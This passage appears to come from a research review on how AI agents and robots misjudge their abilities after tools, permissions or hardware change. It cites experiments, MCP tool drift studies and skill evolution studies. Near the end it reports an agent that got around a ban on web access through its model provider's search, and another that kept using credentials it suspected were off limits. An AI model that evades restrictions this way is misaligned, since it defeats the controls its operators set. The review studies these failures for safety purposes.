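All these checks depend on someone identifying what could go wrong, so McCarthy's qualification problem applies to them too. Zheng and colleagues tested five hazards that their listed conditions didn't cover, such as an approval that expired after the agent read it. The check on listed conditions let all five through in every trial. The version check blocked three because the record itself had changed, but missed the other two, where the change was stored elsewhere.

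The version check is therefore useful for an action that can't be undone, even though it causes many needless stops. A company might want to stop a refund of several thousand dollars if anything in the customer's record has changed, but for a $20 refund it may prefer to test only the conditions it knows about.

Adding a missing condition doesn't always solve the problem. To avoid deleting a file that another record had started to refer to, Zheng and colleagues added a check for such references. The check worked if the reference was already saved, but if another program was saving it at the same moment, all 100 deletions still went through. They prevented this only by making both programs wait for the same lock.

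Tool contracts describe the tool, so they also omit whether the agent is able to use it. In Babu and Iyer's trial, Llama 3.3 70B almost always failed even when hand-made contracts determined which tools it saw. The tools existed and their preconditions held, but Babu and Iyer suspect that the model was incompatible with the way their system made tool calls.

A company can also make its external check account for how well the agent handles refunds. The software can send refunds to a person whenever the agent's recent success rate on them falls below a chosen level. This works only if the company keeps that rate up to date.

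## Experiments with robots and people whose abilities change

An agent's recent success rate can go out of date even when all its tools still exist, because the body or equipment that uses them may have changed. Psychologists have studied this in people by altering their bodies, asking them what they can still do, and comparing their answers with what they can actually do. These experiments come close to measuring how out of date a person's judgement is after a change. A robot's success rate can go out of date in a similar way when an engineer fits a new gripper or moves the robot to another room.

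### Seats and small movements

Mark (1987), in *Eyeheight-scaled information about affordances*, had people wear 10 cm blocks under their feet, which raised the highest seat they could sit on. *Sensitivity to changes in dynamic affordances for walking* reports that their first judgements of that height were fairly inaccurate but improved as they kept judging. It found the same pattern when people wore weights and judged how far they could walk along a narrow path. They improved without practising the walk in the weights or learning whether their judgements were right.

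People do need to move to judge their new abilities, though. Franchak and Adolph (2013), in *Gut estimates*, report that people wearing raised shoes couldn't make these judgements while standing still with their backs against a wall. The slight swaying of ordinary standing was enough to correct the judgements, and practising the task didn't improve them further. Swaying shifts the view in a way that depends on eye height, so it gives people information about their new height.

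### Doorways and practice

Squeezing through a doorway is different because it depends on how far the body compresses, which people can't see from a distance. Franchak and Adolph had 12 adults wear a false belly made of foam and dried beans and asked which doorways they could squeeze through sideways. Their average error was 10.25 cm, and it fell to 2.40 cm after they made 20 attempts at doorways of various widths.

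All 12 people were too cautious at first and refused doorways they could have used. Someone who ignored the belly would have tried doorways that were much too narrow, because in a separate group it added about 10.5 cm to the narrowest passable doorway. The 12 people's uncompressed bodies measured 7.7 cm more than the narrowest doorway they could pass, so they may have allowed for the belly's full size but not for how much it could compress. A person, or an agent, can therefore know about a change and still misjudge its effect.

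Real pregnancy produced no such error. Franchak and Adolph followed 11 pregnant women, most of them monthly, and the narrowest doorway the women could pass through grew by about 1.6 cm a month. Their average error stayed at about 1.6 cm, the same as for adults who weren't pregnant. If the women had judged by their size a month earlier, they would have been too bold by an extra 1.6 cm. They were too bold by only 0.6 cm on average, close to the 0.5 cm for people with unaltered bodies in another of the experiments, so there was little sign that their judgments lagged behind their growth.

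This doesn't prove that daily life had kept the women's judgements up to date, because they could also learn during the test. Each session had about 67 trials, and the women tried to walk through any doorway they thought they could fit through. Another 24 people did the same task wearing the false belly. Their average error over the whole session was only 2.7 cm, and they made their largest mistakes early. Asking the pregnant women for a judgement before their first attempt would have separated what they already knew from what they learned in the laboratory.

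The mix of results matters as well as the number of attempts. In *Rate of recalibration to changing affordances for squeezing through doorways*, people wearing a backpack corrected their judgements only when they experienced both successes and failures. A success doesn't show how much narrower the doorway could be, and a failure doesn't show how much wider it would need to be.

### When people choose what to try

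Outside a laboratory, people have to decide for themselves whether to test a changed ability. Labinger, Monson and Franchak (2018), in *Effectiveness of adults’ spontaneous exploration while perceiving affordances for squeezing through doorways*, put rigid backpacks on 90 adults and let them explore 30 doorways. One group could do anything except try to pass through. The other two groups could also try, and one of them was offered $5 for accurate judgements. Everyone then had to make 15 attempts.

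| Group (30 people each) | Error at first | After free exploration | After required attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not allowed to try | 8.7 cm | 8.6 cm | 3.3 cm |
| Allowed to try | 7.6 cm | 5.3 cm | 3.4 cm |
| Allowed to try, paid for accuracy | 8.0 cm | 5.1 cm | 2.3 cm |

The people who could not try going through the doorways walked up to them, turned sideways and touched the frame. This didn't improve their judgements, but their confidence rose from 5.0 to 5.3 on a seven-point scale. Some of the software agents that Barkan and colleagues tested also grew more confident during a task without getting better at predicting the result.

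The 60 people who were allowed to try the doorways did so on only 34% of trials, and eight never tried. They sensibly chose doorways mostly near the limit of what they could pass, where they were least sure. But they favoured doorways that turned out to be passable, so they had few failures to learn from, and some only put a shoulder in and withdrew it. The chance to earn money made no clear difference to how often people practised, and only 11 of the 30 who could earn it did.

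A software agent that stops attempting refunds while the refund tool is down has the same problem. The travel company could schedule an occasional test refund instead of leaving the agent to decide when to try again.

### Wheelchairs

People using a wheelchair for the first time tend to underestimate the space they need, which is more dangerous than overestimating it. In *Visual estimation of apertures for wheelchair locomotion in novices*, Rodrigues, Galvão and Gotardi found this error among 16 students, who had five minutes to get used to a 90 cm wheelchair before judging which gaps it could pass through. Half of them then made 50 attempts at gaps of different widths, while the other half waited. Both groups improved, with no clear advantage for those who had practised, although eight people per group is too few to rule out a modest benefit.

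Earlier wheelchair experiments found different effects of practice. Rodrigues and colleagues describe one in which novices accepted gaps averaging 93% of the wheelchair's width and did no better after 10 to 14 practice runs. In another, two or three minutes of moving around was enough for people to judge accurately whether they could roll under a barrier. *Influences of head and torso movement before and during affordance perception* tested this barrier task with the head either free or restrained, and Franchak and Adolph report that people could judge the barriers accurately only if they could move their heads. The type of task may explain part of the difference, since head movement gives information about height but may give less about a wheelchair's width.

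The review *Visuomotor Control of Human Adaptive Locomotion* suggests that people adapt quickly only when the movement itself is well learned. It contrasts the wheelchair novices with people who walked through doorways holding a 63 cm bar and turned their shoulders almost exactly as they normally would.

Even a corrected judgement may apply to only one task. In *Calibration of perception fails to transfer between functionally similar affordances*, people wore a backpack and learned either to squeeze through a doorway or to pass through it without touching the sides. Learning one did not correct their judgement of the other. Similarly, an operator should be careful about assuming that an agent's new success rate on simple refunds applies to split payments.

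### SayCan and the chance that a skill will work

Robots can estimate their abilities explicitly. Ahn, Brohan and colleagues (2022) introduced an influential early method, SayCan, in *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*. The robot has a fixed list of skills, such as "pick up the sponge", and scores each one by multiplying two numbers:

score = usefulness for the request × chance of success from here

A skill's usefulness is the probability that a language model gives to the skill's description as the next step. The chance of success comes from a *value function*, a model trained through practice to estimate how often a skill succeeds in situations like the one the robot's camera shows. The robot carries out the skill with the highest score, then scores all the skills again.

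Suppose someone asks the robot to clean up a spill, and an engineer has just fitted a smoother gripper that often drops sponges.

| Skill | Usefulness | Old chance of success | Old score | True chance now | Correct score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up the sponge | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.2 | 0.12 |
| Pick up the cloth | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.21 | 0.7 | 0.21 |

The robot should now choose the cloth, but it will keep choosing the sponge until someone retrains the value function, because the camera still shows a sponge within reach and the value function was trained with the old gripper. Ahn and colleagues acknowledge a related weakness: the system doesn't easily react when a skill fails despite a high predicted value.

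Ahn and colleagues also tested how the robot performed in a different room. Across 101 tasks in a mock kitchen, it chose a suitable sequence of skills 84% of the time and completed the task 74% of the time. In a real office kitchen, the figures were 81% and 60%, so planning declined much less than physical execution. The comparison doesn't measure staleness, because it doesn't show whether the predicted chances of success fell along with the actual ones.

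A developer can easily remove a skill from SayCan by deleting it from the list, but adding one requires both a description and a value function for the new skill. When Ahn and colleagues added skills for using drawers, the robot planned all 21 test requests correctly but completed only 33% of them. It couldn't yet carry out the new skills reliably in sequence.

The scores also only rank the skills, so a useful skill may still come first even if all the useful ones have become nearly impossible. SayCan's list includes an option to finish, but a developer who wants the robot to report an impossible task would also need to set a minimum chance of success below which the robot stops.

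### KnowNo and the guarantee that depends on nothing changing

*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) introduces KnowNo, a rule for when a robot should ask for help. In the paper's example, a person asks a robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave when there is a plastic bowl and a metal one. A language model lists possible next steps as a multiple-choice question and gives each a probability. KnowNo then keeps the options that are plausible enough. If exactly one remains, the robot acts, and otherwise it asks for help.

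The cut-off comes from *conformal prediction*, a statistical method that works like this for a target of 90%:

1. Collect 99 example requests for which the right option is known.
2. For each, subtract the probability that the model gave the right option from 1. A high result means the model did badly.
3. Sort the 99 results and take the 90th smallest. Suppose it is 0.7.
4. On a new request, keep every option with a probability of at least 1 − 0.7 = 0.3.

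If the model gives the plastic bowl 0.5 and the metal bowl 0.4, the robot keeps both and asks which one the person means.

The right option will be among those kept at least 90% of the time if the new request comes from the same source as the 99 examples. The new request's result is then equally likely to fall at any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it has at least a 90% chance of being no higher than the 90th smallest of the examples. The language model doesn't need to be well calibrated, since a poor model just leads to more questions.

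The argument fails if the new requests differ from the examples. Suppose a company reorganises its kitchen, which affects 20% of requests, and the right option passes the cut-off in only 40% of those. The overall rate falls to 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 40% = 80%. The robot won't necessarily ask more questions, because the cut-off is still 0.3 and the model may give a wrong option a high score. The company would have to collect new examples and recalculate the cut-off to restore the guarantee.

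Changing the list of skills can cause the same problem because it changes which options are right. KnowNo always includes a "none of the above" option, which lets the robot recognise that the step it needs is missing, but the old examples may contain few such cases.

Ren and colleagues assume that the robot can carry out whatever step it chooses and that the text given to the language model describes the relevant objects. KnowNo's guarantee can therefore hold even if a robot with a new gripper chooses the right bowl and then drops it. A robot would need both an estimate of its uncertainty about what to do, which KnowNo provides, and an estimate of whether it can do it, which SayCan's value function provides.

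### Detecting failure during a movement

More recent robots often use a single large model that turns camera images and an instruction directly into movements, so there may be no list of skills to score. In *SAFE*, Gu, Ju and colleagues (2025) trained a detector to estimate, from such a model's internal activity, the chance that the current attempt will fail. They trained it on successful and failed attempts at some tasks and tested it on others, in simulation and on real robots. They found that signs of failure were similar enough across tasks for the detector to work on unfamiliar ones.

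Testing the detector on a new task doesn't show whether it would work with a new gripper. If the gripper slips in a way the camera can't see, the model's internal activity may look normal until the object falls. A replacement model would also have different internal activity, so the detector would need retraining even if the robot's body stayed the same.

*Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) presents FAIL-Detect, which needs only successful attempts for training. It raises an alarm when the robot's observations or planned movements become too unlike those in the successful attempts. This should make it more sensitive to a new room or gripper, but the robot might also stop too often, because unusual conditions such as new lighting could set off alarms during movements that would have worked.

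Both detectors use conformal prediction to set their alarm thresholds, so an operator can't rely on the old error rates after a change. New successful attempts would be enough to reset the threshold for false alarms, but the operator would also need some failed ones to estimate how many failures the detector now misses.

### What a software agent lacks

People constantly get feedback from their bodies, and for seats and barriers it corrects their judgement before they attempt the action. A software agent has no equivalent of feeling itself sway on raised shoes, and it may get no evidence of a change until a call fails. The doorway experiments are the closer comparison because people in them also had to act before they could correct their judgement.

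Even there, the people had an advantage over AI agents because they had put on the belly or the backpack themselves and knew that something had changed. Getting stuck was also obvious and harmless. An outdated software call, however, can look like a success, as with the calendar tool in *Experience Rot*.

Doorways can also be ordered by width, so each attempt gives information about many others. A person who fails at 25 cm will almost certainly fail at narrower doorways too. If they know only that their limit lies within a 32 cm range, they can try the middle, then the middle of whichever half remains, and narrow the range to 1 cm in five attempts. A robot could test a new gripper this way with heavier and lighter objects.

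Some software changes are ordered in a similar way. If the travel company's payment provider lowers its refund limit without notice, the company can find the new limit by trying a few amounts on a test account. But if the provider stops supporting split payments, testing more ordinary refunds won't reveal the change, so the company needs a separate test for each kind of refund it must get right.

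## Observations of live tools and deployed agents

Researchers deliberately made nearly all the changes described so far. The practical importance of their results depends on how often real tools change or disappear. This has become easier to measure because many agents now get their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic introduced in late 2024 for connecting models to outside software. An MCP server is a program that offers one or more tools, and a public registry lists thousands of these servers. There is much less evidence on how often deployed agents misjudge a task after a change.

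### Tools that changed under the same version number

In *ProbeID*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) observed 59 tools from 16 published MCP servers for 77 days. The tools only read information, such as files, documentation and weather reports. The researchers first sent each tool a set of test calls three times to measure how much its answers normally varied. They then repeated the same calls on eleven occasions. They counted a tool as changed only if its later answers differed from the original ones by more than this normal variation.

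By the end, ten tools had changed. The researchers excluded three because their own set-up had caused the changes. Two of these had never given a real answer, and the only change was in the error from a closed connection. The third lists the folders that a server may open, and its answer changed after someone renamed something on the researchers' computer. The other seven tools, or 12%, changed while the recorded version of every server stayed the same.

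| Tools | What changed | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| Three weather tools | Conditions, forecast and air quality | Ordinary updates to the data |
| One tool that recommends Amazon cloud documentation | Its answers drifted until day 55, when they differed completely | The service behind the tool, for unknown reasons |
| Two file tools and one demonstration tool | The wording of error messages | A reinstall, probably because it brought in a different version of a supporting library |

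None of these changes clearly made a task impossible. A weather tool should give new answers, and an agent can still read a reworded error message. The excluded folder list comes closer to affecting feasibility, since it concerned what the agent could open. Leaving it out of a count of server changes was reasonable, but an agent would still have to deal with it.

The 12% figure may also not hold for other tools. The researchers chose reputable servers that needed no access key, so they couldn't observe a permission being withdrawn. Of the 59 tools, 18 returned an error on every test call, which would have hidden any change in their normal output.

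### How well the identity check worked

ProbeID is a check that an agent's software can run before using a tool. It repeats some of the recorded test calls and refuses the tool if the answers differ too much from the stored ones. Its main purpose is to catch impostors that copy a trusted tool's description. When each real tool had eight impostors, ProbeID picked the real one 95.6% of the time, while methods that compared descriptions did about as well as guessing. A simpler test of whether the answers were identical worked equally well.

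The check did worse on the real tools. Using a fixed setting on the final set of answers, it refused only three of the seven changed tools. It also refused one whose answers differed only because of a timeout. The reason is the allowance it makes for chance. With *m* test calls, it tolerates a difference of up to

√(ln 40 / 2*m*)

beyond the tool's normal variation, on a scale where 1 means that every answer differs. The allowance is 0.24 with 32 calls but 1.36 with a single call, so a tool with only one test call can never fail. Three of the four missed tools had only one. The fourth varied too much from the start.

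Chen and colleagues also tried the check with an agent on 16 tasks, after replacing some of the agent's tools with versions that gave wrong answers. The agent received wrong values in 15 tasks without the check and in nine with it. The check did not reject any genuine tools. The remaining errors came from two tools whose test calls did not trigger the faulty behaviour. The agent's measured task success was 100% with and without the faulty tools, so that score would not have alerted an operator to the problem.

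The travel company could check its flight search this way. It couldn't check the refund tool without sending real money, unless the payment provider offers a test account.

### How often registry entries change

Bharti (2026), in *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, compared 120 snapshots of the official MCP registry, covering 19,099 servers over 89 days. Within 30 days, 11.9% of entries had changed, including 3.3% whose short description had changed. Among servers with enough observations, three-quarters never changed, while the most active 5% produced 61% of all changes.

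This concentration limits the use of the formula 1 − e^(−*t*/*m*) for the risk of a change between check and action, which assumes that changes arrive at random. About 1.5% of entries changed on a typical day. If the changes had fallen on random servers, about 36% would have changed within 30 days, three times the measured share. Similarly, if a company had 100 tools and the same one changed every day, the daily rate would be 1%. The formula would predict that 26 tools change in a month, when only one does. A company should therefore estimate the rate separately for each tool it relies on.

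A server whose description had changed before was 4.8 times as likely to change it again, but only 5% of servers had such a history. Bharti therefore recommends rechecking a server whenever its text changes and checking the whole registry regularly.

*Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) reports an apparently much higher rate: 51.1% of the 8,900 servers with more than one published version had changed what they advertised. But this covers up to a year and leaves out servers with a single version. If none of the single-version servers changed, about 21% of all servers did. More worryingly, 370 servers moved to a different internet host under the same name, and the protocol doesn't notify existing users when this happens.

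Neither study shows how many tools stopped working, because the registry doesn't store the definitions of individual tools. *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026) comes closer by comparing the first and latest versions of servers. It found that 22.1% of the original tools had been deprecated and 32.5% modified. It also found that the share of remote servers that worked fell from 72.7% to 52.0% over 12 weeks, mostly because of bad-request and internal server errors. *Remote MCP Endpoints After the Stateless Revision* (2026) found that in both October and November, requests for a list of tools failed at about a quarter of the servers that appeared to support a newer version of the protocol.

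Missing tools are therefore common in public collections. But these studies count servers and don't measure how often agents use them. A server that nobody uses can fail without affecting any task, and companies normally choose servers that are better maintained than average.

An update can also leave a tool working but make an old approval out of date. *SchemaCaps* (2026) examined 580 updates to tools' inputs that broke no existing calls and found that 14.5% widened what an agent could do, though two packages accounted for most of these. One of these packages added arguments for local file paths to 37 tools. A manager who approved the earlier version may not have wanted the agent to access local files, and no call would fail and alert them to the change.

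### Skills that fall behind

A *skill* is a folder of written instructions, sometimes with scripts, that an agent loads when a task requires it. *How Agent Skills Evolve* (2026) traced 84,200 skills on the code-sharing site GitHub and found that, much as in the registry, most received little maintenance and a few changed frequently. Ke and colleagues point out that skills have also been removed from OpenAI's public collection, though their own benchmark leaves out removals.

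In *Agent Skill Evolution*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compared the first and last versions of 2,608 revised skills and found that a rule or procedure had changed in 55% of them. Of 120 sampled revisions labelled by hand, 20% followed a change in code or tools and 18% corrected an error.

They then tested how much worse an agent performs when it uses an old copy. They built 80 tasks from real projects, each needing a rule that a later revision had added. The table gives the share of runs in which the agent took the required action.

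| Model | Skill's name and description only | Old instructions | New instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5-9B | 32% | 42% | 58% |
| Qwen 3.5-27B | 40% | 42% | 62% |
| Devstral Small | 34% | 44% | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 49% | 62% | 81% |

Agents did worse with old skill instructions than with new ones, but no worse than with none. In *Experience Rot*, by contrast, agents did much better with no experience than with outdated experience. The likely reason is that the old instructions mostly lacked a rule, which an agent could still find for itself. The outdated experience contained a call that no longer worked, and false information like this can stop an agent from looking for the correct call.

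The study gives less evidence about revisions that cause failures. Deleting a rule reduced how often models followed it by 27 to 33 percentage points, but in many cases the maintainer wanted this because a new rule had replaced the old one. The tasks were also chosen to need the added rule, so the table doesn't show how often an old copy would matter in ordinary work.

A skill can also fail because the agent lacks something the skill requires. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Agent Skills' Downstream Utility*, describe a skill for converting medical units that requires the original unit as input. In the task, the agent had to work out the units itself, so the skill matched the subject but one of its preconditions was not met.

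One study ran 87 tasks with and without skills, using nine combinations of model and scaffolding. Skills raised the average success rate in every combination, but on 32 tasks the same skills helped some combinations and hurt others. On one exam-scheduling task, DeepSeek-V4-Flash succeeded in all three attempts without the skills and ran out of time in all three with them. The skills favoured a method the model struggled to carry out. GPT-5.5, with the same skills and scaffolding, succeeded every time, once by switching to a simpler method. Adding a skill, like enlarging a tool catalogue, can therefore lead an agent to overestimate its own ability.

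Cheng and colleagues recommend that every skill list the tools, versions and permissions it needs, with a way to check them, but they don't count how many published skills fail to do this. *What Keeps Agent Skills from Being Reusable?* (2026) found at least one defect in 91.8% of 138,133 skills. That figure can't be used as the missing count because it includes other defects, the most common being a lack of guidance on when to use the skill.

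A list of permissions may not be enough to show what an agent can do. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) reports that the coding agent Claude Code applies a skill's list of allowed tools, while Anthropic's kit for building agents doesn't read it. Moving a skill from one to the other can therefore change what the agent may do, even if the skill stays the same.

### Refused routes and lapsed approvals

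In *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?*, Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues (2026) collected more than 2,500 runs in which agents acting for different people or organisations had to work together. They sorted the failures into 20 kinds. The agents ran on real products, such as Claude Code and Codex, but all 488 scenarios were constructed rather than taken from deployment.

In one scenario, a team had to find out who won the 2026 World Cup, and only one agent could reach the web. The sandbox blocked that agent's built-in browsing tool, so it told the others that it had no web access. It never tried a shell command, which would have worked. In another run, a different agent with the same access found the answer through the shell. The researchers call the first agent's mistake an *undiscovered capability*. Such a mistake can spread through a team, because no agent in any of the runs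 checked another's factual claim against the source.

In one case, no agent was supposed to have web access, but one discovered that the connection to its model provider could also search the web and used it to get the answer. The team received full marks for the task, although the agent had gone around the restriction.

Both agents were refused, and looking for another route was right in one case and wrong in the other. The right choice depends on whether the refusal applied to one tool or to the web as a whole, so the error message should explain the reason, as with the blocked database actions that Zheng and colleagues tested.

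An agent may also fail by losing track of when an approval, a withdrawal or a new policy takes effect. For example, if a manager approves a refund until noon, and the agent reads the approval at 11:50 but sends the money at 12:10, it has acted on an approval that has lapsed. An agent can also apply a change too early. If the manager announces on Monday that refunds will need approval from Friday, the agent may stop issuing them immediately. The software should therefore store the start and end times of each permission and compare them with the time of the action.

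Shekkizhar and colleagues print transcripts of many of the other failures but not of this one, so it is hard to tell why the agents failed. They also say their study shows which failures occur, not how often. The scenarios were designed to expose such problems, and agents did some of the labelling of the runs.

### What incident reports can show

Developers' incident reports show that permission failures also happen outside constructed tests, when agents are doing real work. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that agents had mistaken routine instructions for permission. In the Hugging Face incident, an agent kept using credentials after recognising that they might be off limits. A detailed report can also reveal the steps that led to a failure, which helps developers reproduce it and test a remedy.

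Calculating a failure rate requires a count of the runs in which nothing went wrong. Two incidents in 1,000 runs would be a serious problem, while two in ten million might be rarer than the same mistake by human staff. Published incidents also include only those that somebody noticed and chose to disclose. Needless stops are especially likely to go unreported because customers rarely recognise them.

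A company can estimate its own rates by checking a random sample of requests, including those the agent declined. Suppose the travel company checks 300 and finds no refund issued without permission. If the true rate were 1%, the chance of finding none would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so the company can be fairly confident the rate is below 1%. It would need a new sample after changing the agent's tools or permissions.
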